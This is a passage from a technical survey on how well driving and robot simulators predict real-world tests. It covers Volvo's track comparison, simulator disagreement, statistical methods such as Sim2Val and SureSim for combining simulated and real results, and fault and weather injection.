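Volvo Cars compared its own software-in-the-loop (SiL) simulator with a full-size automated car on a Swedish test track, as Fei, Andersson and Tingberg (2024) report in *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving*. The tests covered three situations: approaching a stationary car at 70 kilometres per hour, another car cutting in, and a car ahead changing lanes to reveal a stationary one. To stage the dangerous parts safely, the team used a soft dummy car on a low, remotely controlled platform. They drove each situation five times and got four or five usable runs of each.

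The researchers first had to line up the recordings, because a person started each run by hand. At 70 kilometres per hour, a misalignment of a tenth of a second looks like an error of 1.9 metres. They found how far the car was from the target when it began to respond in each run, then aligned the runs at an earlier point, while the car was still driving steadily. Aligning them at the moment the car braked would have hidden any difference in its reaction.

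The team then used two measures of agreement. The Pearson correlation r shows how closely two curves rise and fall together, with 1 as a perfect match. It was above 0.9 for most of the signals. The relative error compares the actual values, where m is the measurement on the track and g the simulated value at the same moment:

relative error = √(mean of (m − g)²) / √(mean of m²)

Relative error is a stricter measure than the correlation coefficient, r. If the simulated car always braked half as hard as the real one, r would still be 1, but the relative error would be 50 per cent. A high r is especially easy to get for the distance to a stationary car, because that distance shrinks in any simulation where the moving car drives towards it.

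By the stricter measure, the simulator reproduced speed best, with errors of 2 to 9 per cent, while errors in forward acceleration were 15 to 37 per cent. When the car ahead changed lanes, the errors in distance were 8, 11, 26 and 44 per cent in the four runs. Comparing the simulation with the average of those runs gave an error of only 14 per cent, because averaging smooths out their differences. A car on the road has to get through each encounter separately, so the individual errors are more relevant. Fei and colleagues say two of the lane-change runs went less well on the track, which made the acceleration figures less accurate.

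These results cover planning and control, but not perception. The simulator's ideal sensors reported every object within view and range, and the team set that range to the distance at which the real car had detected its target. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of a planner update, but it would not test the retrained network that should detect scooters at dusk, because it takes as given the detection distance that engineers want to measure.

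A larger Swedish project ran into the same difficulty. *Challenges of Virtual Validation and Verification for Automotive Functions* (Cabrero-Daniel and Mohamad, 2025) describes how nine partners, including four automotive companies, tested a Volvo XC90 in simulation and on a track over three years. It lists 17 problems the partners met but gives no measurements of the gap between simulation and reality. All ten people who answered the survey had struggled to make simulated sensors match physical ones, in this project or another. The project's sensor models, unrealistically, never missed an obstacle. More realistic models would have to come from the sensor suppliers, who prefer to keep their products' weaknesses secret.

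The track tests also had problems. Sensors failed and left gaps in the data, and there wasn't enough track time to repeat the lost runs. One participant said the small number of runs per scenario "makes it difficult to draw any statistically significant conclusions". The partners also had no agreed standard for how closely simulation and track results should match. A mismatch can come from the simulator, a faulty recording or a test dummy that was out of position, and telling which requires repeated runs.

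Some engineers nevertheless want to replace certain track tests. In *Experimental Correlation of Virtual and Physical Testing for Regulatory ADAS Features*, Saraswat, Vishe and Singh (2026) compared a calibrated simulator with proving-ground tests of driver-assistance functions that regulations require. Their measures included how quickly the brakes responded, the distance between vehicles and how far the car strayed sideways. They concluded that virtual tests could replace physical ones for selected features. This is plausible for a function with a fixed test procedure, such as braking for a standard dummy, because engineers can calibrate the simulator for that procedure. The results are much weaker evidence that a simulator can predict how a self-driving taxi will behave in ordinary traffic.

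The full-size comparisons therefore support simulation most strongly for a car's movement and decisions, while the model car's failures came mostly from perception. Later sections cover sensor tests in bad weather, when perception is even harder to simulate.

### When simulators disagree

Because real tests are expensive, researchers also compare simulators. Biagiola and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two commercial simulators gave inconsistent results for the same pedestrian-detection system, including on whether it had violated safety requirements. At least one simulator must have been wrong in those cases, but a company that owned only one would not have known.

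Fast, crude simulators also disagree with slow, detailed ones. *SimFusion* (2026) combines the two when searching for failures. The search wastes time on failures that appear only in the crude simulator, but a search in the crude simulator misses those that appear only in the detailed one, which the paper describes as worse. *SimFusion* therefore favours the detailed simulator wherever the two are likely to disagree. This saves computing time but assumes that the detailed simulator is correct, and the model car's twin shows that even a simulator built to match one particular car can be wrong.

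Another approach is to trust only what several simulators have in common. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) searches for failures of a lane-keeping system that occur in more than one simulator, and uses machine learning to predict which tests will give conflicting results. How much such a combination helps depends on the rule for combining verdicts. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scenarios would fail on the road. Two simulators each detect 80 per cent of these and wrongly fail 10 per cent of the others, and their errors are independent:

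| The company reports a failure if it occurs in | Real failures found, of 50 | False alarms, of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| one particular simulator | 40 | 95 |
| both simulators | 32 | about 10 |
| either simulator | 48 | about 181 |

Requiring both to fail removes nearly all the false alarms but misses 18 real failures instead of 10. Counting a failure in either one reduces the misses to 2 but leaves engineers with about 181 false alarms to investigate.

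Real simulators are unlikely to make independent errors. Two simulators may both omit glare at dusk or use the same textbook tyre model. If they made identical errors, both rules would give the same result as a single simulator (40 real failures and 95 false alarms), and the second simulator would add only cost. In their survey of 235 studies, Lambertenghi and colleagues note that agreement between simulators does not establish agreement with physical tests, and recommend that tool makers document what their simulators share.

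Biagiola and colleagues found that two simulators used together predicted failures in a digital twin better than either did alone. Their method begins by training or fine-tuning the driving network for each simulator, which makes sense for comparing simulators. But a company that used this method to test a particular update would be testing several variants of the network it plans to install.

### A correct ranking with the wrong failure rate

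Even a simulator that gets every failure rate wrong can be useful for choosing between versions. Researchers who test robot arms often rely on this, because success is easy to count and they usually want to know which policy is best. Suppose five versions of a policy succeed in 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 per cent of real attempts. In simulation they succeed in 62, 66, 70, 74 and 78 per cent. These figures follow a straight line:

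simulated success = 54 + 0.4 × real success

The Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates is 1, and the simulator ranks the versions correctly. But if the company requires a success rate of 75 per cent, the fifth version passes in simulation even though it fails in 40 per cent of real attempts. Each real improvement of 10 percentage points also appears as only 4 in simulation, so engineers need more simulated runs to detect it.

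Errors like these are easy to produce. If a simulator places every object in good light, within easy reach and the right way up, all policies score higher. Poor policies gain the most because they had the most failures to avoid, but they still rank below the good ones.

If simulated and real scores always had a straight-line relationship, a company could measure it once with real tests and use it to convert every simulated score into an estimate of the real one. The next section describes more careful versions of this correction. But an update can depart from the line, as the careless grasping policy described earlier does, because it gains more from the simulator's errors than its predecessor did.

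The ranking from real-world tests is also uncertain. Suppose two policies truly succeed in 60 and 70 per cent of attempts, and a laboratory tries each 20 times. The worse policy will come out ahead about one time in five, and the two will tie about one time in ten. When a simulator and a small real-world experiment rank two similar policies differently, the simulator may be right.

Updates are harder to rank than a collection of unrelated policies because an update is normally very similar to the version it replaces. Researchers usually calculate the correlation between simulated and real results over policies that range from poor to excellent, and even a rough simulator can sort most of those correctly. A high correlation over that whole range does not guarantee that the simulator will rank two similar versions correctly, which is what the company needs.

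### Whether replay scores predict closed-loop driving

The same problem affects open-loop tests, in which a planner proposes a path for each moment of a recorded drive but never follows it. Developers like these tests because they are fast, repeatable and based on real data, but mistakes cannot build up in them. Suppose a planner steers 2 centimetres too far left at every step. Replay puts the car back on the recorded path each time, so the error stays at 2 centimetres. In a closed-loop test, 50 such steps without correction would take the car a metre off course.

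*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of learned driving systems, lists this as one of several structural reasons why open-loop and closed-loop tests disagree. Open-loop scores also tend to penalise any path that differs from the human driver's, even a safe one, and the recorded traffic can't react to the vehicle being tested. Closed-loop results have other sources of error, such as the simulator's physics and chance events.

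*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published scores on two benchmarks. NAVSIM scores planned paths on recorded drives, and Bench2Drive lets the planner drive in a simulator. Eight methods had complete scores on both. The study measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the two rankings and ignores the size of the scores:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

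Here n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's places in the two rankings. The overall scores had a correlation of 0.90. If the second ranking swapped first with second, third with fourth, fifth with sixth, and seventh with eighth, every d would be 1, Σd² would be 8, and ρ would be 1 − 48/504, or 0.90. A planner's developers could therefore get a correlation that high and still choose the worse version in all four neighbouring pairs. The study reports clear inversions between the rankings.

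Progress along the route was the part of the NAVSIM score that best predicted closed-loop results, with a correlation of 0.83. The collision score had a correlation of only 0.45, which could easily be chance with just eight methods. Very cautious planners did well in NAVSIM but lost points in the closed loop for driving too slowly or running out of time. Some of that difference comes from what the two benchmarks reward, so it does not show that cautious planners are less safe.

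A test of a single system supports the same conclusion. *iPad* (2025), which presents a learned driving system, compared 20 saved states from that system's training. These resemble a series of updates more than eight unrelated methods do. The overall open-loop score and the progress score rose and fell with the closed-loop result, but the collision-related scores moved the opposite way, so versions that looked safer in replay tended to drive worse. The study tentatively attributes this to the recorded cars not reacting. For example, a car that brakes earlier than the human driver did may be "hit" by a recorded car behind it that would have slowed down in reality.

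One possible improvement is to weight errors in the planned path by a measure of uncertainty instead of treating them all as equal. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that the weighted score tracked actual driving better than the usual open-loop measures, both in simulation and on a remote-controlled model car. The researchers call this a preliminary step and leave full-size cars to future work. The comparisons of NAVSIM and *iPad* scores with Bench2Drive used no physical car, so they show only how well one computer test predicts another.

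*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* recommends using at least one test on real recordings and one with traffic that reacts, and for now this advice seems sound. If the two tests give conflicting results for an update, engineers have a good reason to test it on a track.

### What 235 studies leave unproven

The individual experiments are small, but there are many of them. Of the 235 studies in the survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 132 directly compared simulation with reality or matched the two in some way. Many of these compared camera images or lidar scans, which can be done with existing recordings, without driving a real car through the same dangerous situations as a simulated one. Only 50 studies had a reference that was real in every respect, from the road to the controls, and included an experiment with a physical vehicle or other hardware.

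Only 34 of the 235 studies reported safety outcomes such as collisions or time to collision. Of the 61 studies that combined different types of measurement, such as sensor data and driving behaviour, nine used at least three of the survey's four types, including three that used all four. A study needs several types to trace an error from source to effect, for instance from a missing reflection to a late detection, late braking and a crash. The model-car experiment came closer to this than most because it removed perception and found that the failures disappeared.

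These counts cover only peer-reviewed studies published in English. Companies probably have far more matched tests than they release, and experiments in which the simulator did badly may be less likely to be published. Other researchers can't easily check most of the published results, because 188 of the 235 studies released no code, data or other material.

The most useful missing figures are how often an update that passes in simulation fails in reality, and how often one that fails in simulation would have passed in reality. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for shared collections of matched tests that report both, with separate results for routine situations and for those close to the pass limit. Without separate results, a simulator could show 99 per cent agreement with reality just because most situations are easy.

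The formula that RAND used for road miles can also be used to estimate how many side-by-side tests are needed. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 simulated passes would fail in reality, a company would have to repeat about 300 passed scenarios with a real vehicle and see no failures. The scenarios would have to be a random sample of the passes, and the claim would cover only the kinds of situation they came from. Volvo's published comparison covered three situations, and the model car test used three courses.

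It is also unclear how much of this evidence stays valid after the next update. The survey proposes experiments that make controlled changes to the driving software, the simulator or the sensors, then compare repeating only the affected matched tests with repeating all of them. If the smaller set missed few disagreements, companies could keep most of their old evidence, but if it missed many, each retrained perception network would need its own 300 real tests before anyone could make the same claim about its simulated passes.

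## How simulated and real tests are combined into one estimate

Suppose the robotaxi company has put its updated taxi through 100 real encounters with a scooter rider and 10,000 simulated ones, and wants to know how much room the taxi leaves the rider on average. The real encounters give an unbiased estimate with a wide margin of error, while the simulated ones give a precise estimate that may be wrong because every run contains the simulator's errors. Pooling all 10,100 results would not help, because the simulated results would dominate the average. The company can get a better estimate by also re-creating each of the 100 real encounters in the simulator. These matched pairs show how simulated and real results are related, and engineers can use that relation to combine the two sets.

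### Control variates

*Sim2Val*, a 2025 NVIDIA paper by Luo, Yang and colleagues, combines simulated and real tests using an old statistical method called control variates. Suppose the taxi leaves an average gap of 1.50 metres in the 100 real encounters and 1.80 metres in the simulated copies of those encounters. In the other 10,000 simulated runs, the average is 1.70 metres. Judging by the simulator, the 100 real encounters happened to be slightly easier than usual, so the real average is probably too high. The method therefore lowers it by a fraction of the 10-centimetre difference between the two simulated averages. If that fraction is 0.8, the estimate is 1.50 + 0.8 × (1.70 − 1.80), or 1.42 metres.

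The simulator is too generous by 30 centimetres in this example, but that error drops out because the method uses only the difference between two simulated averages. In general, with F for a real result and G for a simulated one:

estimate = mean of F + β × (mean of G in the extra runs − mean of G in the pairs)

The weight β determines how far the simulator can move the estimate. With n pairs and k extra runs, the variance of the estimate (the square of its typical error) is:

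Var(estimate) = Var(F − βG)/n + β²Var(G)/k

If β is 0, the simulator has no effect, and if β is too large, its random variation makes the estimate worse. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives the best value:

β = k/(k + n) × Cov(F, G)/Var(G)

Cov(F, G), the covariance, measures how much real and simulated results rise and fall together. Putting this β back into the variance gives:

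Var(estimate) = (1/n) × (1 − k/(k + n) × ρ²) × Var(F)

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation between real and simulated results. Real tests alone would give a variance of Var(F)/n, and the middle factor is the share of that variance that remains when simulated results are included. With 100 pairs, 10,000 extra simulated runs and a correlation of 0.9, that share is 0.198, so the 100 real tests are as informative as about 505 real tests without a simulator (100/0.198). With a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to about 133.

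| Correlation ρ | Worth of 100 real tests with 1,000 extra simulated runs | With 10,000 | With unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 129 | 133 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 180 | 194 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 379 | 505 | 526 |
| 0.99 | 917 | 3,378 | 5,025 |

The last column is n/(1 − ρ²), the upper limit however many simulations are run. Endless runs would give the simulator's exact average, but no information about the part of the real results that the simulator fails to predict. A company whose simulator has a correlation of 0.5 gains almost nothing from buying ten times as much computing. Improving the simulator until the correlation reached 0.9 would help far more.

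### 138 real drives that did the work of 807

Luo and colleagues tested the method with an NVIDIA simulator that rebuilds recorded drives. For intersections, they had 138 real drives, each paired with a simulated copy, and 781 extra simulated drives. They estimated the average closest distance to another vehicle, and the simulated drives reduced the variance of that estimate by 82.9 per cent. They would have needed 807 real drives to get the same precision without simulation. On curved roads, with 75 pairs and 423 extra simulated drives, the reduction was 69.5 per cent.

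The correlation at intersections was 0.995, so simulated drives were almost as good as real ones for this purpose. Even with a perfect simulator, the 138 real drives would have been equivalent to only 919 real drives, because that was the total number of real and extra simulated drives.

However, all the recordings came from the same driving policy that the team then ran in the simulator. A car that repeats its own drive in a reconstruction of the same street will probably stay close to its original path and keep nearly the same distance from other cars. An updated policy may leave that path, and the reconstruction is less reliable away from it. The experiment shows how much real testing a good simulator can save for a version that has already driven on real roads, but it did not test an update.

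The same paper reports a more modest result for open-loop and closed-loop tests. Using nuPlan, a public driving dataset, Luo and colleagues treated open-loop tests as the runs that need few resources and closed-loop simulation as the runs that need many. At intersections, the open-loop results cut the variance by up to 22 per cent. The correlation between the two kinds of test was only about 0.43 for one measure, how often the time to collision fell below one second. The team therefore trained a small network to predict the closed-loop result from several open-loop scores and features of the scene. Using its predictions in place of G raised the largest cut to 35 per cent.

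### Prediction-powered inference

A closely related method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the simulated average and adds a correction from the pairs:

estimate = mean of G in the extra runs + mean of (F − G) in the pairs

For the taxi, this gives 1.70 + (1.50 − 1.80), or 1.40 metres. The method is the control-variate formula with β fixed at 1, so the simulated results always get full weight. If real and simulated results have the same variance and correlation ρ, the differences F − G have a variance of 2(1 − ρ)Var(F). Even with unlimited simulation, the method is then more precise than real tests alone only if ρ is above 0.5.

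*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents SureSim, a version of this method for robot arms. Its confidence interval remains valid with few real tests, as long as scores have a known minimum and maximum and the tests are a random sample. The usual formulas for confidence intervals are only approximate in small samples.

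The team tested SureSim on about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They photographed each object, used software to turn the photographs into three-dimensional models, and ran the same pick-and-place task with the real arm and in simulation. One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and the team tested how well it handled other objects. Its real and simulated scores correlated at 0.72. With 60 pairs of real and simulated tests and 700 extra simulated objects, the width of the 90 per cent confidence interval shrank from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. SureSim needed over 25 per cent fewer real trials to reach that width than real testing alone would have. For a second, more general policy called π₀, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction in real trials was over 20 per cent.

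A robot policy can behave differently each time it runs, so one simulated run poorly predicts one real run. To improve the pairing, the team used the same random seed in both and averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different starting positions. They also had to use online libraries for the extra simulated objects, because nobody had real counterparts for thousands of models. If the library objects are easier to grasp than the toys, the estimate will be too high, and the pairs can't correct this because they contain only toys.

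In *Beyond Binary Success*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a much larger benefit from prediction-powered inference on a delicate grasping task. They estimated the success rate of the π₀.₅ policy three times, each time with 20 paired trials. Real trials alone gave estimates from 55 to 75 per cent, with a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points. Prediction-powered inference reduced the standard deviation to 2.6 points and gave estimates close to the 65 per cent found in a larger real test.

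Most of that improvement was probably luck. The real and simulated results agreed in 41 of the 60 pairs, which is a correlation of about 0.32. With a correlation that low, even the best weight would reduce the typical error by only about 5 per cent, and a weight of 1 would increase it. Three estimates are also too few to measure a standard deviation reliably.

### When simulation adds nothing

Badithela and colleagues also found a case in which their method did not help. The correlation of 0.59 for π₀ came from tests with four starting positions, one of which was harder than the others both in reality and in simulation. When the team left out the hard position, the correlation fell to about −0.05, and no amount of simulation made the interval narrower than it was with real tests alone. The simulation evidently reproduced the difference between hard and easy positions but did not predict which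 objects the robot would drop. A high correlation across a mix of easy and hard tests can therefore disappear when a company looks at only one kind of test.

Luo and colleagues had a similar problem with a four-legged robot. They measured how closely it followed speed commands in 200 real runs, and the results had a correlation of only 0.07 with those from simulation. Adding 400 simulated runs reduced the variance of the estimate by about 0.3 per cent. A learned correction based on the commanded speeds raised the correlation to 0.62, and they report that matching the result without simulation would have taken 38 per cent more real tests. But that figure leaves out the 50 pairs of real and simulated runs used to train the correction. Compared with using all 200 real runs directly, the variance fell by only about 6 per cent, equivalent to about 12 extra real runs.

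In theory, the best β can never make an estimate worse, because it goes to zero when the simulator is useless. In practice, engineers have to estimate β from the same small set of pairs. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated the cost of errors in that estimate. For results with a bell-shaped distribution and unlimited simulation, a tuned weight is better than real tests alone only if:

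ρ > 1/√(n − 2)

The correlation has to be above 0.24 with 20 pairs and above 0.07 with 200. The four-legged robot was almost exactly at that limit. Mani and colleagues also show that using the same pairs to choose β and to calculate the margin of error tends to make the margin too small. Engineers can avoid this by choosing β on half of the pairs, estimating on the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the results. This raises the required correlation for 20 pairs to 0.35.

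Badithela and colleagues found the same kind of overconfidence in control-variate intervals. In a test that used one simulator in place of the real world, these intervals contained the true average less often than they should have, and adding simulated runs could make this worse. This is a serious defect in a safety estimate because the company would see the margin of error shrink and assume the estimate had improved.

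A small sample also makes it hard to know how useful the simulator is. If 20 pairs of real and simulated tests show a correlation of 0.7, the true correlation could easily be anywhere from 0.37 to 0.87. With unlimited simulation, those 20 real tests might therefore be as informative as anywhere from 23 to more than 80 real tests alone.

### Using data from earlier versions

A company that updates its software often has few real tests of the latest version but many of earlier ones. It can't pair the old tests with new simulated runs, because the old software might have behaved differently in the same situation. Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *X4Val*, found a way to use such data without pairs. They train a network on results from old versions, other regions or simulators to predict how the current version will do in a given scene. The estimate is then:

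estimate = mean prediction over many scenes + mean of (real result − prediction) in tests of the current version

The old results affect only the predictions. If the network overestimates performance because the old version was better in rain, the tests of the current version correct for this on average, as long as the network was not trained on those tests. To avoid wasting data, the team divides the current tests into groups, trains a separate network for each group using only the other groups, and averages the results.

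One experiment used six versions of a small driving policy, each trained on more data than the last. The team had 1,000 results for each of the five older versions, 200 for the newest, and 257 more scenes without results. X4Val reduced the variance of the estimate by 38.4 per cent compared with using the 200 results alone, which made it about as precise as an estimate from 325 results. Some of this gain didn't depend on the older versions, because open-loop scores and scene features already predicted the results well.

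This experiment took its "real" results from closed-loop simulation, so it doesn't show how well X4Val predicts driving on actual roads. The versions also differed only in how much data they were trained on. An update that changes the sensors or the network's structure might have much less in common with earlier versions.

A second experiment treated Germany as a new market for a policy trained in the United States. The team estimated how far the policy's planned position was from the recorded one after three seconds. X4Val used American results and nearly 87,000 extra German scenes to reduce the variance of the German estimate by 15 to 20 per cent compared with using the German test results alone. It still needed those test results for the correction, so it reduces the need for local testing but can't replace it.

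### Betting on the next real result

Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, do without pairs altogether. Their method tests the real robot one trial at a time and uses simulators to decide how much each result should count:

1. A bank of simulators with different settings predicts the average result m and its variance v.
2. The algorithm compares m with the current estimate τ and bets that the next real result will be higher or lower. The size of the bet is b = λ|m − τ|/v, up to a maximum of 1, where λ sets how cautious the betting is.
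3. After the real trial, the algorithm's imaginary wealth rises or falls, and the result enters the estimate with weight b.
4. Simulators that predicted the result well count for more in the next round.

The weighted average has a smaller expected squared error than a plain average only if it reduces the variance by more than the square of the bias it adds. For independent trials under the same conditions, unequal weights fixed in advance always increase the variance, so any gain has to come from weights that depend on earlier results. That dependence is also the source of the bias.

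Growing wealth is evidence that the simulators have a predictive advantage, because without one the chance of finishing with at least 20 times the starting wealth is at most 5 per cent. However, Mahboob and colleagues caution that wealth is not the probability of having a better estimate.

The team tried the method on a robot arm that moved a small bucket to a target. The simulators were probability distributions with no model of the arm. Most banks of these simulators still gave better estimates than plain averaging, but a deliberately biased bank did not. The comparison used 90 overlapping series of 30 trials, all drawn from the same 119 trials, so it contained far less independent evidence than 90 separate series would. The best-performing version of the method used the true average and variance, which are unknown in a real test, and no one has yet proved how close the practical version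 comes to it. An estimate that knowingly accepts some bias is harder to defend in a release decision than one that corrects it.

### Bounding the gap

Engineers sometimes need to know the largest possible gap between two models instead of the average one, for example to design a controller that never hits a wall. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, calculate such a limit for every state x of a robot and every command u:

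|f̂(x, u) − f(x, u)| ≤ γ(x, u)

Here f gives the robot's next state according to simple equations, f̂ gives it according to a detailed simulator, and γ is the simulation gap function. The researchers compare the two models on a fine grid of states and commands and train a neural network so that its output stays above every difference. They then add a margin to cover the points between grid positions. The margin depends on a limit on how quickly the gap can change, called a Lipschitz constant. They estimate this constant from data, and the guarantee fails if the estimate is too low.

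The method was tested on a simulated pendulum and a simulated wheeled robot. The robot hit an obstacle when its controller ignored the gap, but avoided the obstacle when the controller allowed for the gap. However, the bound was very loose. For movement in one direction, the network's largest value was 0.11 and the margin adds about 0.20, so the total is about as large as the 0.3 that the robot can travel in one step.

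The method also becomes impractical for more complex systems, because its grid grows as quickly as a full grid of test scenarios. A taxi's situation, for example, includes the position and speed of every nearby road user, as well as the taxi's camera images.

Despite the paper's title, the bound covers the gap between simple equations and a detailed simulator. It applies to a real robot only if that simulator is accurate, which side-by-side tests would have to show. It also assumes that the simulator always gives the same result for the same state and command. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) tested a controller based on an earlier bound of this kind in a simulator with random variation, where that assumption is false. It crashed in 44 of 1,000 runs. Their new bound allows for randomness and holds with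 a stated probability, provided the variance has a known limit. But it applies to the robot's average next state, so a single run can still exceed it.

### Averages and rare disasters

The methods that combine real and simulated results estimate averages, and a good average can hide a few terrible results. A car that gives scooter riders 10 centimetres more room on average after an update could still hit one in every 10,000. In *Sim2Val*, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that average performance may not capture safety-critical problems and leave measures of the worst results to future work.

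If engineers estimated the average number of crashes per encounter instead, the pairs would contain too few crashes to be useful. Suppose the taxi crashes in 3 of the 10,000 extra simulated encounters and in none of the 100 pairs, either in reality or in simulation. All the real results are zero, so the covariance and β are zero too. The control-variate estimate of the crash rate is therefore zero. Prediction-powered inference gives 0.0003, which is the simulated crash rate with a correction of zero.

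Neither answer is very informative about the crash rate on the road. If simulation and reality agree in all 100 paired tests, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that they disagree about a crash in fewer than about 3 per cent of such encounters, and that limit is 100 times the estimated crash rate. SureSim's interval would at least be wide enough to show this uncertainty, whereas a margin of error calculated from the correction's observed variance would wrongly imply that the correction is exact.

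The average also describes only the mix of situations in the tests. If half of the taxi's test encounters happen at dusk but only a twentieth of those in service do, the estimate will be for a taxi that has half its encounters at dusk. Engineers can correct for this by reweighting the results, as in importance sampling, if they know how common each situation is in service. The mix in test-track results is especially unlikely to match the mix in service because staff choose the scenarios, often for their difficulty.

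### Why an update needs new pairs

An update can also change the relation between simulated and real results. Suppose the taxi's old version left riders an average gap of 1.70 metres in simulation and 1.40 on the road. The updated version also averages 1.70 in simulation, but its retrained network handles real dusk images badly, so its true average on the road is 1.10. If the company reuses the correction of −0.30 from the old pairs, it will again estimate 1.40 metres, and running more simulations would make this wrong estimate look more precise.

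New pairs remove that bias, but reusing the old correlation would still make the result look too certain. Suppose real and simulated results vary equally, and their correlation was 0.9 for the old version but is 0.5 for the new one. If the company keeps the old β, its 100 new pairs give an estimate about as precise as 110 real tests would, rather than the 505 it expected. The true typical error is more than twice the one it would report. Engineers should therefore recalculate β, the correlation and the margin of error from tests of the new version, and use old results only to train a predictor, as in X4Val.

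A high correlation between the new version's simulated and real results may not help the company decide whether the update is an improvement. Much of the correlation can arise because some encounters are harder than others for any version. Subtracting the old version's result from the new one's in each encounter cancels most of that shared difficulty and leaves the effect of the update, which the simulator may predict much less well. To find out, the company has to run both versions through the same encounters, in reality and in simulation, and calculate the correlation between the real and simulated differences.

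## Testing for degraded conditions: weather, faults and lost services

Matched tests in ordinary traffic can show how far to trust a simulator on a clear evening when every sensor works, but they reveal little about the same taxi in fog, with a loose camera cable, or in a district where the traffic lights and phone network have failed. Engineers have to create such conditions on purpose, by worsening the simulated weather or breaking something, and watch how the system responds.

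### Injecting a fault

Breaking something on purpose is called fault injection. For the taxi's encounter with the scooter rider at dusk, it could go as follows:

1. Engineers choose where the fault enters. If they remove camera images, they test all the software that uses those images. If they delete the rider from the list of detected objects, they test only the planning.
2. They set the size of the fault, such as one lost image in ten or a camera turned by 4 degrees.
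3. They set when the fault starts and how long it lasts. A half-second gap in the images matters little on an empty road but a great deal as the rider pulls out.
4. They write down the safe response before the run, with a deadline. For example, the taxi must notice within 0.3 seconds that the images have stopped, slow down using its other sensors, and leave the rider at least a metre.
5. They run the scenario with and without the fault, on both the old and the new version. Without all four runs, they can't tell whether the update made the taxi more sensitive to the fault.

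The choice of scenario can decide whether a fault looks harmless. In ADDT, the hardware-in-the-loop framework described earlier, Yu and colleagues dropped camera frames during three manoeuvres and counted a run as a failure if the simulated car left its lane or hit another vehicle. The table shows the percentage of runs that succeeded:

| Frames dropped | Car-following | Sharp bends | Overtaking |
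|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6 | 100 | 97.1 |
| 2% | 99.6 | 99.6 | 87.5 |
| 5% | 97.9 | 96.3 | 73.8 |
| 10% | 94.2 | 88.8 | 54.6 |

Dropping 2 per cent of frames had no measurable effect while the car followed another, but it made one overtaking manoeuvre in eight fail. A team that tested the fault only while the car was following would have missed those failures.

A drop rate also doesn't specify when the images are lost. A camera that takes 20 images a second and loses 10 per cent of them loses 120 a minute. If the losses are random, the chance of losing five particular images in a row is 1 in 100,000, and the software can usually fill the gaps. A loose connector might lose all 120 in one block, leaving the taxi without a camera for six seconds, in which it travels 83 metres at 50 kilometres per hour.

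Testing for memory faults takes many more runs, because neural networks tolerate most of them. The same kind of flipped bit may have no effect in one run and cause a crash in the next. In one overtaking run, Yu and colleagues flipped bits in the perception software, which then failed to detect the car ahead for three frames. The planner treated the space as free, and the test vehicle drove into it.

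Yu and colleagues did not test any of these faults on a real car. Engineers could cheaply check the dropped-frame results, though, by disconnecting a car's camera on a proving ground and comparing the car's response with the simulated one.

A test of lost satellite positioning has to model what happens after the signal disappears. In a tunnel, a taxi can estimate its position from its wheels and motion sensors, but errors build up. If its estimated heading is wrong by half a degree, its estimated position will be 4.4 metres off to the side after 500 metres, which is more than the width of a lane. A good test also covers the tunnel exit, where the signal returns and the estimated position suddenly jumps. A taxi running the update could drive well inside the tunnel and then swerve at that moment. The next section, on opponents, covers deliberate jamming, which can look similar at first.

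Radio links can also fail partially. Software can easily detect a link that stops delivering messages, but one that delivers every message 20 seconds late may appear to work normally while the taxi acts on old instructions.

### How weather changes camera, lidar and radar data

Fog makes distant objects fade into grey. A common way to add it to a camera image calculates a new colour for each pixel from its distance d:

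I = J × e^(−βd) + A × (1 − e^(−βd))

J is the colour in clear air, A is the colour of the fog, and β measures how thick the fog is. A simulator knows the distance at every pixel, but engineers who add fog to a real photograph have to estimate it, and errors in those estimates put patches of fog in the wrong places.

Fog affects lidar more than cameras because the laser light must travel to the object and back. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, β is about 0.03 per metre. A scooter rider 50 metres away keeps 22 per cent of the normal contrast in a camera image, but returns 5 per cent of the laser light that would come back in clear air. Fog droplets can also produce false points, as raindrops do.

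Radar waves are several millimetres long, much longer than a fog droplet, so fog hardly weakens them. Heavy rain removes roughly a third of the signal from an object 100 metres away, but this shortens the radar's range by only about a tenth because the signal already falls steeply with distance. Water on the sensor cover and reflections from spray may cause more trouble, and a model that only weakens the signal would leave out both.

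Dirt stays on a sensor, so a splash of mud on a lens covers the same part of every image until someone cleans it off. If a simulator puts the splash in a different place in each image, the software can see a rider in the next image who was hidden in the last, which it couldn't do on the road.

### Whether synthetic weather predicts real losses

For cameras, the evidence is fairly encouraging. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) tested networks trained on ordinary city images to label every pixel of a street scene. It compared their scores on artificially damaged images with their scores on ACDC, a set of real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The two sets of scores had a very strong positive correlation, which was higher still when the study used each network's worst result on the artificial images instead of its average. *SemSegBench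 & DetecBench* (2025) made the same comparison and also found a strong correlation for artificial snow alone.

Both papers conclude that researchers don't need to collect images in real bad weather for this purpose, but that goes too far for a safety test. As with robot policies, the ranking can be right while the scores are wrong. For example, a network could lose 10 points in artificial fog but 30 in real fog. The average also includes image damage unrelated to weather, so the correlation may exist partly because some networks cope better with any poor image.

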